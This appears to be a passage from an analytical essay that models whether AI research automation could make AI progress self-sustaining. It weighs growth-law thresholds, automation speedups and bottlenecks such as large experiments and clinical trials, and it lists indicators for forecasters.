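With 50 successful ideas, the largest gain is typically about 17 units. For a large number of successes, n, the typical largest gain grows in proportion to n^(1/1.5), so ten times as many successes make it about 4.6 times as big. The total gain becomes ten times as big on average.

| Ideas and tests | Ideas found to work | Average total gain | Typical largest gain |
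|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ideas, all tested | 50 | 150 | 17 |
| 10,000 ideas, all tested | 500 | 1,500 | 80 |
| 10,000 ideas, 1,000 tested at random | 50 | 150 | 17 |
| 10,000 ideas, 1,000 tested after screening | 250 | 750 | 51 |
| 10,000 ideas, all tested, but only 1% of the extra ones work | 140 | 420 | 35 |

Extra ideas add nothing when the number of tests is fixed and there is no way to choose which ideas to test. The screen in the fourth row lets through a tenth of all ideas but half of those that work, which recovers much of the benefit. Skill at picking ideas therefore becomes more valuable as ideas become easier to produce.

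Real tests also let some bad ideas through. If a test wrongly passes 5% of useless ideas, the second row includes 475 false successes alongside the 500 real ones. False successes make up the same share of all successes as in the first row, but there are ten times as many for other teams to build on before anyone notices. Tests on small models can also miss the best ideas. Suppose any method worth more than 20 units looks useless in a small model. The team's average total then falls by only about 22%, but no single gain can exceed 20 units.

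The last step is to add falling returns. Gains from extra effort overlap, and λ in the growth law measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 0.75, ten times as much effort makes progress 10^0.75, or about 5.6, times as fast at first. The pace then falls as the easier improvements run out. If β is 2 and effort increases only once, knowledge ends up 10^(λ/β), or about 2.4, times as high as it would have been. Progress stays faster only if effort keeps growing faster, which might happen if each improvement in AI also enlarges the research workforce.

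### When research speeds itself up

Let A be the efficiency of AI methods. With a fixed number of chips, a company whose models become twice as efficient can run roughly twice as many AI researchers. If research effort L therefore equals k × A, where k is a constant, the growth law becomes

growth rate of A = θ × (kA)^λ × A^(−β) = θ × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

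Progress can accelerate gradually after crossing the threshold. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last. If the first takes six months, the formula reaches infinity after about seven and a half years, though some physical limit would intervene first. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* also warns that close to the threshold, explosive growth might take decades to have much effect on the economy.

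Effort may not grow in proportion to A. If it grows as A^s, the condition becomes s × λ/β > 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) split s into how much a model's abilities improve with better methods and how much those abilities add to research. They consider the second the hardest part to measure.

They estimate λ/β from history. When progress is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For a rough example using figures they cite, suppose staff grow 2.5-fold a year, computing power grows 3.3-fold, and staff make up a third of research costs. Effort then grows about threefold a year, and the ratio depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

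| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Calculation | λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | ln 1.5 / ln 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 times | ln 3 / ln 3 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | ln 3.5 / ln 3 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | ln 10 / ln 3 | 2.1 |

The data can't show whether the ratio is above or below 1. Outsiders have little information about training compute since 2024, headcounts include people who do no research, and companies publish nothing about how much computing power their AI researchers use. Past progress also came from staff and computing power growing together, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when only the number of AI researchers grows.

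Cunningham and colleagues also calculated that acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point rise on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, though they see signs that it is rising. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Anthropic's polls show how far such reports can differ from measured progress.

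Feedback too weak to make progress self-sustaining can still raise the pace a lot. If feedback has a fraction f of the strength needed, and other inputs keep growing steadily, progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − f) times the pace those inputs would produce alone. An f of 0.5 doubles the pace, and an f of 0.6 multiplies it by 2.5. METR's estimate of a doubling therefore doesn't show that AI progress has become self-sustaining. If growth in staff and chips stopped, progress with an f of 0.6 would gradually slow down.

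### The case for rapid acceleration

Those who expect software improvements to accelerate progress rapidly can point to what has already happened at Anthropic. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. AI was still mainly assisting people, though researchers described early signs that it was contributing independently to the most important parts of training.

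A ceiling on AI's contribution can also rise very quickly as AI takes over more of the work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that are all necessary. If AI does a share γ of them at almost no cost, and the laboratory moves its budget to the rest, his formula implies a maximum speedup of

1 / (1 − γ)^k

Here k is 1 if the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and larger if extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another.

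| Share of tasks that AI does | Maximum speedup, k = 1 | Maximum speedup, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

A forecaster who sees only modest gains at 50% automation could therefore be badly wrong about what happens at 99%. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The last few tasks could take much longer to automate than the extrapolation suggests, since people will probably automate the easiest ones first.

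Researchers may also need fewer large experiments than sceptics expect. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, argues that they can extrapolate from smaller ones, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though relatively few training runs are at the largest scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million, on more powerful chips, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Better models can also earn money that pays for more chips. According to a July 2026 note on METR's website, none of the proposed bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it.

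### The case for bottlenecks

Jones's model also supports the opposite view, that greater intelligence adds less and less to the pace of research unless AI also learns to do new tasks. A small increase in AI's productivity at its current tasks speeds up research by that increase times AI's share of research spending. If AI accounts for 20% of spending, making it 10% more productive speeds up research by about 2%. That share shrinks as AI improves at the same tasks, because laboratories spend more of their money on whatever is still scarce.

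Large experiments may be the scarcest input to AI research. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI, separates advances that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large models. Three of the first kind together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5 times in a small model. Advances of the second kind, chiefly the Transformer, gave gains of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. If the next such advance also looks useless in a small model, millions of small experiments could miss it.

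Josephson's evidence is limited. The test model had only 165 million parameters, and the classification relied partly on published work instead of tests at several sizes. Nearly all the large advances were the Transformer or its derivatives, so the pattern depends on very few independent cases. Josephson replies to Davidson that the experiments leading companies call small now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. If so, a company with many chips could still make rapid progress, but a company with few could not, even with better AI researchers.

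Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Companies would hardly spend so much on experiments if thinking could easily replace them. But an attempt to measure how well labour can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

More AI researchers may also interfere with one another's work. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of them might make limited progress if nobody can divide the work well and recombine the results. Poor coordination would lower λ in the growth law.

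AI could also produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that part falls to zero, the total cost only halves. Some improvements also have low limits. If software uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better software can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, so benchmark scores could rise faster while progress on less clearly defined work does not speed up.

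These limits matter more outside computing. Suppose designing a drug takes one year and testing it takes nine. Even if AI could design the drug instantly, it would save only 10% of the time. AI might help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. If it raised the approval rate for drugs entering trials from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines.

The evidence for faster progress at Anthropic is stronger than the evidence that any single bottleneck will soon stop it, so forecasters should expect AI models to keep improving over the next year at a faster pace than before October 2025. Over longer periods, a confident forecast of either an explosion or a slowdown is hard to defend because the value of λ/β is uncertain. Forecasts for medicine should depend much less on this dispute, since trials will limit the pace either way.

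### What should move a forecast

The Epoch index offers a simple starting point. If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year from 174, it will reach 188 by November 2027. At 1.4 times that pace it would reach about 194, and at 1.9 times about 201. These faster cases borrow ratios from Anthropic's version of the index, so they are only rough. A forecaster could also watch for the following:

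| Subject | Favours continued acceleration | Favours a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch index in November 2027 | About 200 or more | About 188 or less |
| Methods that AI agents discover in small models | Most of the gain remains in large models | Most of the gain disappears |
| Growth in chips and staff | Progress keeps its pace when this growth slows | Progress slows with it |
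| AI's role in training new models | AI runs whole projects that people used to lead | AI still mainly assists people |
| Work that is hard to verify | Improves about as fast as benchmark scores | Falls further behind |
| Productivity gain per point on the index | Rises above 15% | Stays near 9% or falls |

The third row would be especially informative, because self-sustaining acceleration means progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs. Companies could make the last row much easier to judge by publishing how much computing power their AI researchers use and running controlled trials of how much newer models help.

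Evidence should change a forecast very little if people who expect rapid progress and people who expect bottlenecks would both predict it. Epoch found that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding tool merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. People who expect bottlenecks would predict such a rise too, since they agree that AI makes code easier to produce. The number of announced breakthroughs is an even weaker guide, because it would rise if ideas became easier to generate, even if the number of useful results stayed the same.
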